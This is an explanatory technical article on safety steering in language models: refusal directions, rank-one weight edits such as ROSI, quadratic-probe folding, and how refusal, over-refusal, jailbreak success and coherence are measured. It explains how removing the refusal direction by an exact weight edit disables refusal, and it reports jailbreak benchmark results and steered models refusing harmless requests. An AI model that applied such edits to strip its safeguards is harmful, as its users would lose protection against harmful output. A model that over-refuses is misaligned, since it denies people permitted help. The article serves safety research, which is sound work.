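# Weight-level safety steering in language models: effects on refusal and coherence across model families

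## Refusal, steering and how their effects are measured

Safety steering is a group of methods for changing how a trained language model handles harmful requests, usually without further training. Some methods change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. Others change its weights (or parameters), the fixed values it learned in training. The aim is usually to make the model refuse more harmful requests, but the same intervention can also make it refuse harmless ones or make its text collapse into repetition. The size of these effects varies between model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or Mistral's models. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 0.5 to 24 billion parameters.

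### Where refusal comes from

A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one). A base model will continue any text it is given, including toxic or false text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two phases of post-training that change this behaviour. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to recognise and respond to instructions. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Safety training uses the same methods, with harmful requests in the data and refusals as the preferred answers.

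A refusal is a response that declines a request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split it into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale for declining. In their experiments, including the stock statements in training led models to rely on superficial cues, while training on the rationales alone reduced mistaken refusals at a comparable level of safety.

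A safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, information that could be used for a holiday show or a bomb. The company's newer approach trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. Anyone measuring refusal has to decide how to treat safe answers that contain no refusal.

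### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, stacks of identical layers. For every token, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, which starts as the token's embedding and which each layer then modifies. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector by itself. Both add their output to what is already there:

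$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The equations leave out some details, such as normalisation. At any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which also points out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. That is why a vector added from outside at one layer can affect every later layer.

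If a model treats harmful and harmless requests differently, its residual stream should differ between them, and the simplest way to find the difference is to subtract averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At one layer $l$ and one token position $i$, the refusal direction is

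$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over the harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean over the harmless ones. Some papers call the same vector the safety direction.

The vector depends on the token position where the activations are read. Arditi and colleagues read them at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, before the model begins to answer. Llama 3.1 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors. The one chosen is the vector that, on a small validation set, has the most control over refusal and the least effect on other behaviour. The same subtraction at the last token of the instruction itself gives a different vector, the "harmfulness" direction that *HARC* (2026) treats separately from refusal.

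Two dimensions are enough to see how this works (real models have hundreds or thousands). Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 14) and (6, 12), and two harmless ones produce (1, 9) and (1, 11). The means are (5, 13) and (1, 10), so

$$r = (5, 13) - (1, 10) = (4, 3)$$

This vector has length 5. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each component of an activation by the matching component of this unit vector and adding the results gives the activation's position along the direction. The harmful mean sits at 11.8 and the harmless mean at 6.8. A new harmless request with activation (0, 10) sits at 6.0. Adding $r$ moves it to (4, 13), at 11.0, close to where harmful requests normally lie, so the later layers receive an activation typical of a harmful request even though the request is harmless.

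In practice, researchers add $\alpha r$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the request above would move to 8.5, about a third of the way from the harmless mean to the harmful one. But $\alpha$ alone is a poor measure for comparing steering across models, because their activations can differ in length. Adding a vector of length 5 to the activation (0, 10), which has length 10, is an intervention of relative strength 0.5. In a model whose activations have length 100, a vector of the same length would have a relative strength of 0.05.

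Arditi and colleagues tested the direction on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests that they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction disabled refusal of harmful requests. A single vector per model could therefore be used to cause or prevent refusal, which is much stronger evidence of its role than a correlation between activations and harm.

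The finding has held up on newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in 14 languages. Adding a direction extracted from English prompts cut Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of the languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. The model refused little in Yoruba to begin with, which suggests that steering works best where training has already taught the model to refuse.

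It is less clear what the vector represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might just as easily represent "harm" or "danger" as refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several distinct directions that share a large component.

### Changing activations or changing weights

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. It leaves the stored model unchanged, so the effect lasts only as long as the operator runs modified code to apply it.

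Steering can be made to depend on the prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a small detector that scores each prompt once and adds the refusal direction only if the prompt looks harmful. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, this lowered the success rate of one type of attack from 98% to 5%. They also report that a simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires, does equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the direction controls refusal in a different architecture than that steering adds to the detector's defence.

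A weight edit changes the model's parameters once, so it adds no extra computation per token, and anyone who downloads the edited weights gets the edited behaviour. Undoing the edit requires restoring the original weights. The edit also applies to every input, harmless or harmful. *WAQS* (2026) describes edits of this kind as static because they add or remove a direction regardless of what the user asked. One example is the method for strengthening refusal that Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Turning the Spell Around*, which adds a rank-one update (the product of a column vector and a row vector) to the weights.

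Later training can, however, undo the effect of a permanent weight edit on a model's behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. In the models whose refusal had been suppressed, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while their reinforcement learning set-up removed only 2%. Further training reversed only 0.4% of the edit to the weights on average, so refusal returned mainly through other weight changes. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any later training. That also seems right for edits that strengthen refusal, which they did not test.

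### What the measures count

The harm refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines or answers safely. Abu Shairah and colleagues compute it on 550 harmful instructions from the CatQA set, using Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content, as the judge. An older method that needs less compute looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues use both kinds of score because phrase matching cannot establish whether a response is harmful or coherent. A harm detector can also pass meaningless text as safe, since such text contains nothing harmful.

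Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that a model answers, which Abu Shairah and colleagues measure on 512 Alpaca instructions. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, and it is most common with requests that only look harmful, such as the programming question "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). Few everyday prompts like Alpaca's look harmful, so a model can answer 99% of them and still refuse many harmless requests that do. Test sets such as XSTest, which Bosco and Srinivasan use, include safe prompts worded to sound dangerous.

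The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, that obtain a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that with $p = 0.01$, the chance of success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, although no single attempt is more effective. The measured rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, two human raters agreed with the automated judge 94.8% of the time, but agreement among four automated judges was only 72.8%.

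Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid, because two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly. The meaning of "success" also varies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies the term to harmless Alpaca prompts, where a low rate means that steering made the model refuse.

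None of these measures captures whether the text is any good. Perplexity is the traditional check. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and *Selective Steering* (2026) uses it as one of four coherence measures. For a text of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

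A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity on ordinary human text is a reasonable test of whether an intervention has damaged the model. Many steering papers instead compute it on the steered model's own output, where it can be badly misleading because text that repeats in a loop is very easy to predict and so gets a low perplexity.

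In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered small Qwen and SmolLM models towards topics such as carrots and got repeated sentences like "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Across their experiments, perplexity had zero correlation with a judge model's fluency ratings. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. They steered topics and toxicity, so the figure for refusal could differ, but the reason perplexity failed to track fluency is not specific to the topic being steered.

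Judged coherence is meant to measure coherence directly. A second language model rates whether the text is fluent, on topic and free of loops, often from 0 to 100. In the prompt used in *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), 0 means text that is not valid English and 50 means rambling, but a factually wrong answer can still score 100. The prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also mentions hallucinations, so scores from different prompts are not interchangeable. Human checks give moderate support to these ratings. Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 texts by hand, and agreement with their fluency judge was 0.62 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

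Utility means performance on ordinary tasks. Papers usually report it with benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Picking an option requires almost no writing, so MMLU can miss damage that appears only in longer answers.

### One edited model, seven scores

Consider an invented chat model and a weight edit that is somewhat too strong. All the percentages come from sets of 100 prompts.

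| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm refusal rate (harm detector) | 80% | 98% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 4% |
| Benign compliance (phrase matching) | 99% | 96% |
| Over-refusal on lookalike prompts | 8% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Perplexity of the model's own answers | 11 | 6 |
| Judged coherence on ordinary harmless prompts | 90 | 66 |

In this example, reading the outputs shows that 60 of the 98 "safe" responses to harmful requests are real refusals and 38 are loops in which the detector found nothing harmful. On the ordinary harmless prompts, the model refuses 4 times, gives 66 good answers and loops 30 times. Phrase matching counts these loops as compliance because they contain no apology, although only 66% of the responses are useful answers. The loops also lower perplexity. A paper that reported the harm refusal rate, attack success rate, benign compliance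 and MMLU would therefore describe a clear success, and perplexity would appear to confirm it. Only the coherence score is lower because of the loops, averaging 66 across 70 readable responses at about 90 and 30 loops at about 10.

A high coherence score does not rule out over-refusal. If an edit made the model decline every request in one polite sentence, the model would have a harm refusal rate of 100% and quite possibly a coherence score above 90. The over-refusal would show up only on harmless prompts.

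## How a steering vector can be written into the weights

To make the effect of activation steering permanent, an editor has to change a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. Every transformer layer has two of these: the output matrix of attention and the down-projection, which is the last matrix of the MLP. Let $W$ be one of them and $x$ its input. Adding a rank-one update $v k^\top$ to $W$ gives

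$$(W + v k^\top)x = Wx + (k^\top x)\,v$$

The edit moves the output along $v$ in proportion to $k^\top x$. If $v$ is the refusal direction, the edit steers towards refusal with a strength that varies from token to token.

Suppose $v$ is the vector $r = (4, 3)$ from the earlier example and $k = (0.1, 0)$. For the input (10, 3), $k^\top x$ is 1, so the edit adds exactly $r$. For (2, 5), it is 0.2, so the edit adds a fifth of $r$. For (−5, 1), it is −0.5, so the edit subtracts half of $r$, which pushes the output away from refusal. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in all three cases.

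### Constant shifts and bias terms

A rank-one update therefore equals a fixed steering vector only if $k^\top x$ has the same value for every input. This is approximately true when all inputs share a large common component and $k$ points along it. The safety edits in the next section depend heavily on the choice of $k$.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, learns a sum of rank-one updates to the weights. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets each update as steering with a strength that depends on the input. One of LoRA's two small matrices holds the vectors $k$, which set the strengths, and the other holds the steering directions $v$.

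A shift that is exactly the same at every token requires a bias, a fixed vector that some layers add after multiplying by the weight matrix. Adding $\alpha r$ to the bias of the down-projection adds $\alpha r$ to the residual stream at every token, just as steering after that layer would. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a steering vector as a change to the bias and LoRA as a change to the matrix. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) similarly compares steering to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only bias vectors.

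Many current models have no bias in the right place. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write the MLP of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the input, $W_g$ and $W_u$ expand it into two longer vectors, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies matching components, and $W_d$ is the down-projection. None of the three matrices has a bias, so storing a constant shift in such an MLP would require adding one, and the software that runs the model would have to support it. The formula doesn't cover attention's output matrix, and individual releases can differ, so the exact model's configuration is worth checking.

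Removing a direction is easier. Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. To remove it from the output $Wx$, we subtract $\hat r(\hat r^\top W x)$, which is a rank-one update with $v = -\hat r$ and $k = W^\top \hat r$. The subtracted term is linear in $x$, so no bias is needed. Suppressing refusal can therefore be an exact weight edit if the editor applies this update to every matrix that writes to the stream. In a model without biases, a weight edit can only approximate adding a fixed amount of refusal.

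### When small weight changes and activation changes match

Adila and colleagues ask more broadly when a change to activations can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning the weights. Changing the MLP's input $h$ by a small amount $\Delta h$ changes the product $W_g h$ by $W_g \Delta h$, while changing the matrix by $\Delta W_g$ changes the product by $(\Delta W_g)h$. The same holds for $W_u$, and both kinds of change then pass through the rest of the MLP in the same way. Steering before the MLP can therefore imitate fine-tuning to the extent that $W_g \Delta h$ matches $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $W_u \Delta h$ matches $(\Delta W_u)h$.

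Fine-tuning also changes the down-projection $W_d$, which adds $(\Delta W_d)m$ to the output, where $m$ is the input to $W_d$. Steering before the MLP has no matching term, but a correction added after the MLP can supply it. The whole analysis is first-order, meaning it ignores errors that grow with the square of the change, so it is reliable only when the change is small.

A correction computed from the MLP's output alone still misses part of what fine-tuning does. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's full output. The rest came from attention and the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past each part of the layer unchanged. Adila and colleagues therefore intervene "post-block", after the MLP's output has joined the stream, so that the correction can depend on everything in the stream.

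Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the MLP's output just before it joins the residual stream gives the same sum as adding $v$ just afterwards. A bias on the down-projection is therefore a post-block intervention. Where a correction is added matters only if the correction depends on the activation.

Adila and colleagues tested such corrections by training a small adapter at every layer, which multiplies the activation by a low-rank matrix and adds the result back. On six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives 0.4% to 1.5%. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model. When the team trained only a constant vector at each layer, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. Constant vectors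 can evidently achieve much of what fine-tuning does on these tasks, but none of the tasks involved refusal. Adila and colleagues also warn that the equivalence may fail for large changes, which safety steering often uses.

Weight changes and activation changes have different limits, even when both are small. A layer's output is $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $F(x)$ is what the layer computes from it. An edit to the output matrix can change only $F(x)$, while a linear adapter placed after the sum must apply the same transformation to $x$ and $F(x)$. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer then turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged, but we want it to turn −2 into −1 while still turning 2 into 4.

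- An edit that rescales $F$ cannot change the result for −2, because $F(-2) = 0$.
- An adapter that halves the output turns −2 into −1, but it also turns 4 into 2.
- Both together succeed: with $F$ tripled and the sum halved, −2 gives −1, and 2 gives $0.5 \times (2 + 6) = 4$.

Adila and colleagues tested the combination on nine pairs of model and benchmark. Training both parts at once brought little benefit, since they tended to learn the same directions. When the team forced the two parts to use perpendicular directions, the combination matched or beat every alternative in five of the nine cases, but never by more than 0.6 points over the next best.

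### Turning weight updates back into vectors

Converting a weight update into a steering vector tests more directly how much a constant vector can capture. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA updates for three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. They then measured how fast the model's activations change as the update is scaled up from zero, and averaged this rate over many prompts to get a steering vector for each layer.

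This loses information because the activations may not change in proportion to the size of the update, and the change may differ between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove upper bounds on both errors, using second derivatives that measure how far the response departs from a straight line.

They scored how often the output showed the requested styles, alone and in combination:

| Model | Weight updates | Constant vectors at all layers |
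|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% |

The vectors retained most of the effect in the Qwen model and about half or less in the other two. For analogies in Mistral, the score fell from 76% to 0.3%. Errors that build up across layers may cause part of the loss, because Mistral did better (42.5%) with steering at a single layer. The table is weak evidence about differences between model families, because the three models also differ in size and the results concern writing style rather than refusal. It does show that a weight update and its best constant approximation can behave very differently.

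### Attention matrices

Attention has four matrices, and they do different jobs. The query and key matrices determine how much attention each token pays to the others. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what information each token passes on, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it to the stream. For one attention head (one of several copies that work in parallel), the output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

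where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. A rank-one update $v k^\top$ to the value matrix shifts this output by

$$\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, k^\top x_j\Big)\, W_O v$$

The bracket is a single number, so the context changes only the size and sign of the shift, which is always along $W_O v$. An update to the output matrix also shifts the output along a fixed direction, $v$. Query and key updates change the attention weights $a_{ij}$, so the shift is a mixture of the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$, and its direction depends on the tokens in the context.

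*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves this contrast for linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. In its experiments, query and key updates also needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the effects of the two kinds of update did not simply add up. The proof also covers only the immediate shift. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn a shift in one direction into different changes for different prompts.

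Updating only the queries and keys has a further limit. As *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out, such an update only reweights the existing values, so a head's output remains a weighted average of them. The refusal component of that output therefore cannot be stronger than the strongest one already available from some token in the context. This makes the value and output matrices the natural targets for refusal, including in methods that edit single components, such as the one by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026). Query and key changes are useful when the edit's effect should depend on context. *MetaSteer* (2026) changes all four matrices for this reason. Its update is fixed after training, but the effect on attention still depends on the surrounding text.

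If a value matrix has a bias, a constant shift can also be added there. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to their weighted average. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) proves this for image-generation models, and the same algebra applies to the equation above.

### Folding an input-dependent correction into the weights

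Steering can also depend on the input by design. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that steering works better with a separate strength for each token, but this normally requires extra code while the model runs. *WAQS* avoids the extra code by choosing a correction simple enough to build into a weight matrix.

The method starts with a probe, a small classifier that scores how strongly an activation $y$ expresses a concept. A linear probe has the same slope everywhere and so gives a constant steering vector. The *WAQS* probe is quadratic:

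$$f(y) = y^\top P y + p^\top y + c$$

Its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, is $2Py + p$ and changes with $y$. Steering along it gives

$$y' = y + \alpha(2Py + p) = (I + 2\alpha P)\,y + \alpha p$$

This is a matrix times $y$ plus a constant. If $y$ is itself the output of a layer, $y = Wx + b$, an editor can get the same result by replacing the layer's parameters once:

$$W_{\text{new}} = (I + 2\alpha P)W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = (I + 2\alpha P)b + \alpha p$$

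*WAQS* proves that quadratic functions are the most complex smooth probes for which steering can be written into the weights. With any other smooth probe, the steered activation is not a matrix times $y$ plus a constant, so the model has to compute the correction at each token.

In the earlier example, the harmful mean was 11.8 along the refusal direction and the harmless mean was 6.8. Suppose the probe scores a position $s$ along that direction as $11.8s - s^2/2$, which is highest at 11.8. The slope is $11.8 - s$, so steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves $s$ to $0.5s + 5.9$. The factor 0.5 goes into the weights and the 5.9 into the bias. An activation at 11.8 stays there, while one at 6.8 moves to 9.3. In this invented case, steering moves the harmless activation more than the harmful one, so a correction that depends on the input does not necessarily target harmful prompts.

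There are two obstacles to folding the correction in exactly. First, the formula for $b_{\text{new}}$ leaves $\alpha p$ even when the original layer has no bias, so the edited layer needs one. Second, in the residual stream, the correction would also have to multiply what the skip connection carries, and there is no matrix there to change. *WAQS* acknowledges this second problem. When it compared seven positions in the model, steering the residual stream gave the best score on one truthfulness measure, even though exact folding is generally impossible there.

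The best evidence that the input dependence matters comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On Llama 2 7B, the quadratic probe scored 20.4%, but using only its average direction lowered the score to 13.5%, about the same as a linear probe. However, a plain difference in means scored 18.8% and did less damage to the model's prediction of ordinary text (a loss of 2.17 against 2.41, where lower is better).

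For refusal, the evidence is thinner. *WAQS* tested it only on Llama 2 7B, against three automated jailbreak methods:

| Steering method | GCG attack success | TAP attack success | GPTFuzz attack success | Accuracy on GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| Linear probe | 10 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 21.8% |
| Difference in means | 10 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 22.6% |
| Angular steering | 9 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 22.5% |
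| Spherical steering | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 19.5% |

*WAQS* describes the quadratic probe as having the lowest attack success on all three, but spherical steering, which rotates activations, scored 0 on GCG, with some loss of maths accuracy. Most of the other differences are small. The comparison has no row for the unsteered model, so readers cannot tell how much any of the methods improved safety.

Editing the weights also gives only a small gain in speed over adding a fixed vector at run time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edited model generated 2,637 tokens per second, the same as the original, while adding a fixed vector at run time reduced this by 0.3%, to 2,629.

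### What a permanent edit gives up

Activation steering lets the operator choose the steering strength for each request. A company that runs one copy of a model for both a homework app and a group of vetted toxicologists could steer strongly towards refusal in the app and switch the steering off for the toxicologists. After a weight edit, both groups get the same model. Even an edit like that of *WAQS*, whose effect varies with the activation, applies one fixed rule to every prompt, whoever sends it. A weight edit also cannot be limited to cases where a separate detector finds harm, as conditional steering can.

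*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility as one criterion for comparing ways to adapt a model. It recommends changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. This would mean writing a minimum level of refusal for all users into the weights and using steering to make exceptions for particular users.

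A rank-one edit is easy to store and reverse. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the update consists of two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix, and subtracting their product restores the original weights up to rounding. But the edit changes the model for everyone who uses that copy. To treat users differently, the company would need a second copy of the model, or it could keep the two vectors separate and apply them only to some requests. Keeping them separate takes little memory but requires the custom code that a permanent edit avoids.

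## Rank-one safety injection

Rank-one safety injection (ROSI) is Abu Shairah and colleagues' method for strengthening refusal. It adds a rank-one update to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, using the same refusal direction for each. The team tested it on nine ordinary chat models and four "uncensored" ones, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety.

### How the edit works

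The first step is to find the direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues extract one candidate per layer from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. They choose among the candidates much as Arditi and colleagues did, and reject any that change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. Their measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. If a token $t$ has probability $p_t$ before and $q_t$ after, then

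$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

and the limit is 0.1. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" the other 10%. A direction that shifts these figures to 75% and 25% has a divergence of 0.07 and passes. One that shifts them to 70% and 30% has a divergence of 0.12 and fails. The limit applies to the choice of direction, so the finished edit can still change harmless answers by more than this.

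The second step is the edit itself. Let $s$ be the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and let $w$ be the mean of the rows of a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. ROSI replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, w^\top$$

The vector $w$ takes the place of $k$ in the general rank-one formula, so the edit adds $\alpha (w^\top x)\,s$ to the output for an input $x$. The paper doesn't give the values of $\alpha$, so readers can't compare the strength of the edits across models.

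A small example shows what the mean row does. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The mean row is $w = (2, 1)$, so the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input $x$ | Original output $Wx$ | $w^\top x$ | Edited output $W'x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 3.3) |
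| (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | −3 | (−3, −3.3) |
| (1, −3) | (−5, 3) | −1 | (−5, 2.9) |

The edit pushes the output for (1, 1) towards refusal and the other two away from it. This happens because $w^\top x$ is simply the mean of the output's coordinates. If $W$ has $d$ rows $W_1, \ldots, W_d$, then

$$w^\top x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} W_j x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (Wx)_j$$

Nothing in this formula relates the mean to harm or refusal. The output (−5, 3) already has a component of 3 along $s$, towards refusal, but its mean is −1, so the edit weakens that component. The edit would not change an output whose coordinates average zero.

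All of this follows from the formula, and Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report it as a finding. They describe the intended effect as a "small, consistent push" towards refusal. That description fits if a matrix's outputs have a mean of the same sign and similar size at most tokens, which is quite possible in a real model. But if the mean is usually negative in some layer, a positive $\alpha$ usually pushes away from refusal there.

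The push from each matrix is also limited. The mean of a vector's coordinates cannot exceed its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096, so each edited matrix can add a vector at most $\alpha/64$ as long as its own output. The effect on behaviour can still be large, because the model's 32 layers contain 64 such matrices and their pushes add up in the residual stream.

### A push that depends on the refusal component

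Removing the refusal direction subtracts whatever component an output has along $s$. The exact reverse would enlarge that component, using the update $\alpha\, s s^\top W$. ROSI is often easiest to understand as the opposite of removal, but it differs from this exact reverse. For the output (−5, 3), the exact reverse would give (−5, 3.3), while ROSI gives (−5, 2.9).

A later method is much closer to this reverse. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use the update

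$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that lies in a chosen subspace. To find the subspace, they run harmful prompts through the model and take the few directions that account for most of the matrix's output. For an output $h = Wx$, the edit adds $\alpha (r^\top \Pi h)\, r$, so its strength depends on how far the output already points towards refusal within that subspace.

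Chhabra and colleagues expect harmless prompts to produce outputs mostly outside the subspace, which the edit would hardly affect. They prove the formula for the push but not this expectation, which depends on the model. As in ROSI, the push can be negative, but its meaning is clearer here because it moves an output that points away from refusal further away. The edit therefore widens existing differences between prompts.

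### Results on nine chat models

Abu Shairah and colleagues used two detectors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to judge answers to jailbreaks. The table gives percentages before and after the edit. The last three columns are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Harm refusal | Benign compliance | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 6.2 → 3.4 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
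| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 5.3 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 5.6 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 36.0 → 7.0 | 31.6 → 12.8 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 52.7 → 6.7 | 12.5 → 1.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
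| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 40.3 → 11.7 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 32.3 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 1.6 | 81.2 → 43.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 52.0 → 15.3 | 20.9 → 7.8 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

Harm refusal rose in all nine models, most in Yi 6B. Five of them already refused more than 98% of plain harmful requests, so their rates could rise by less than two percentage points. The gain in Qwen2.5 3B, from 99.5% to 99.6%, amounts to one request out of 550.

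The jailbreak results are more informative. Qwen2.5 3B looked almost perfectly safe on plain requests, yet the DAN jailbreak succeeded 52.7% of the time before the edit and 6.7% after it. ROSI lowered the success rate of nearly every attack on every model, except where it was already zero. But it did not make the weaker models safe. WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 37% to 62% of the time against Yi and the four Qwen models.

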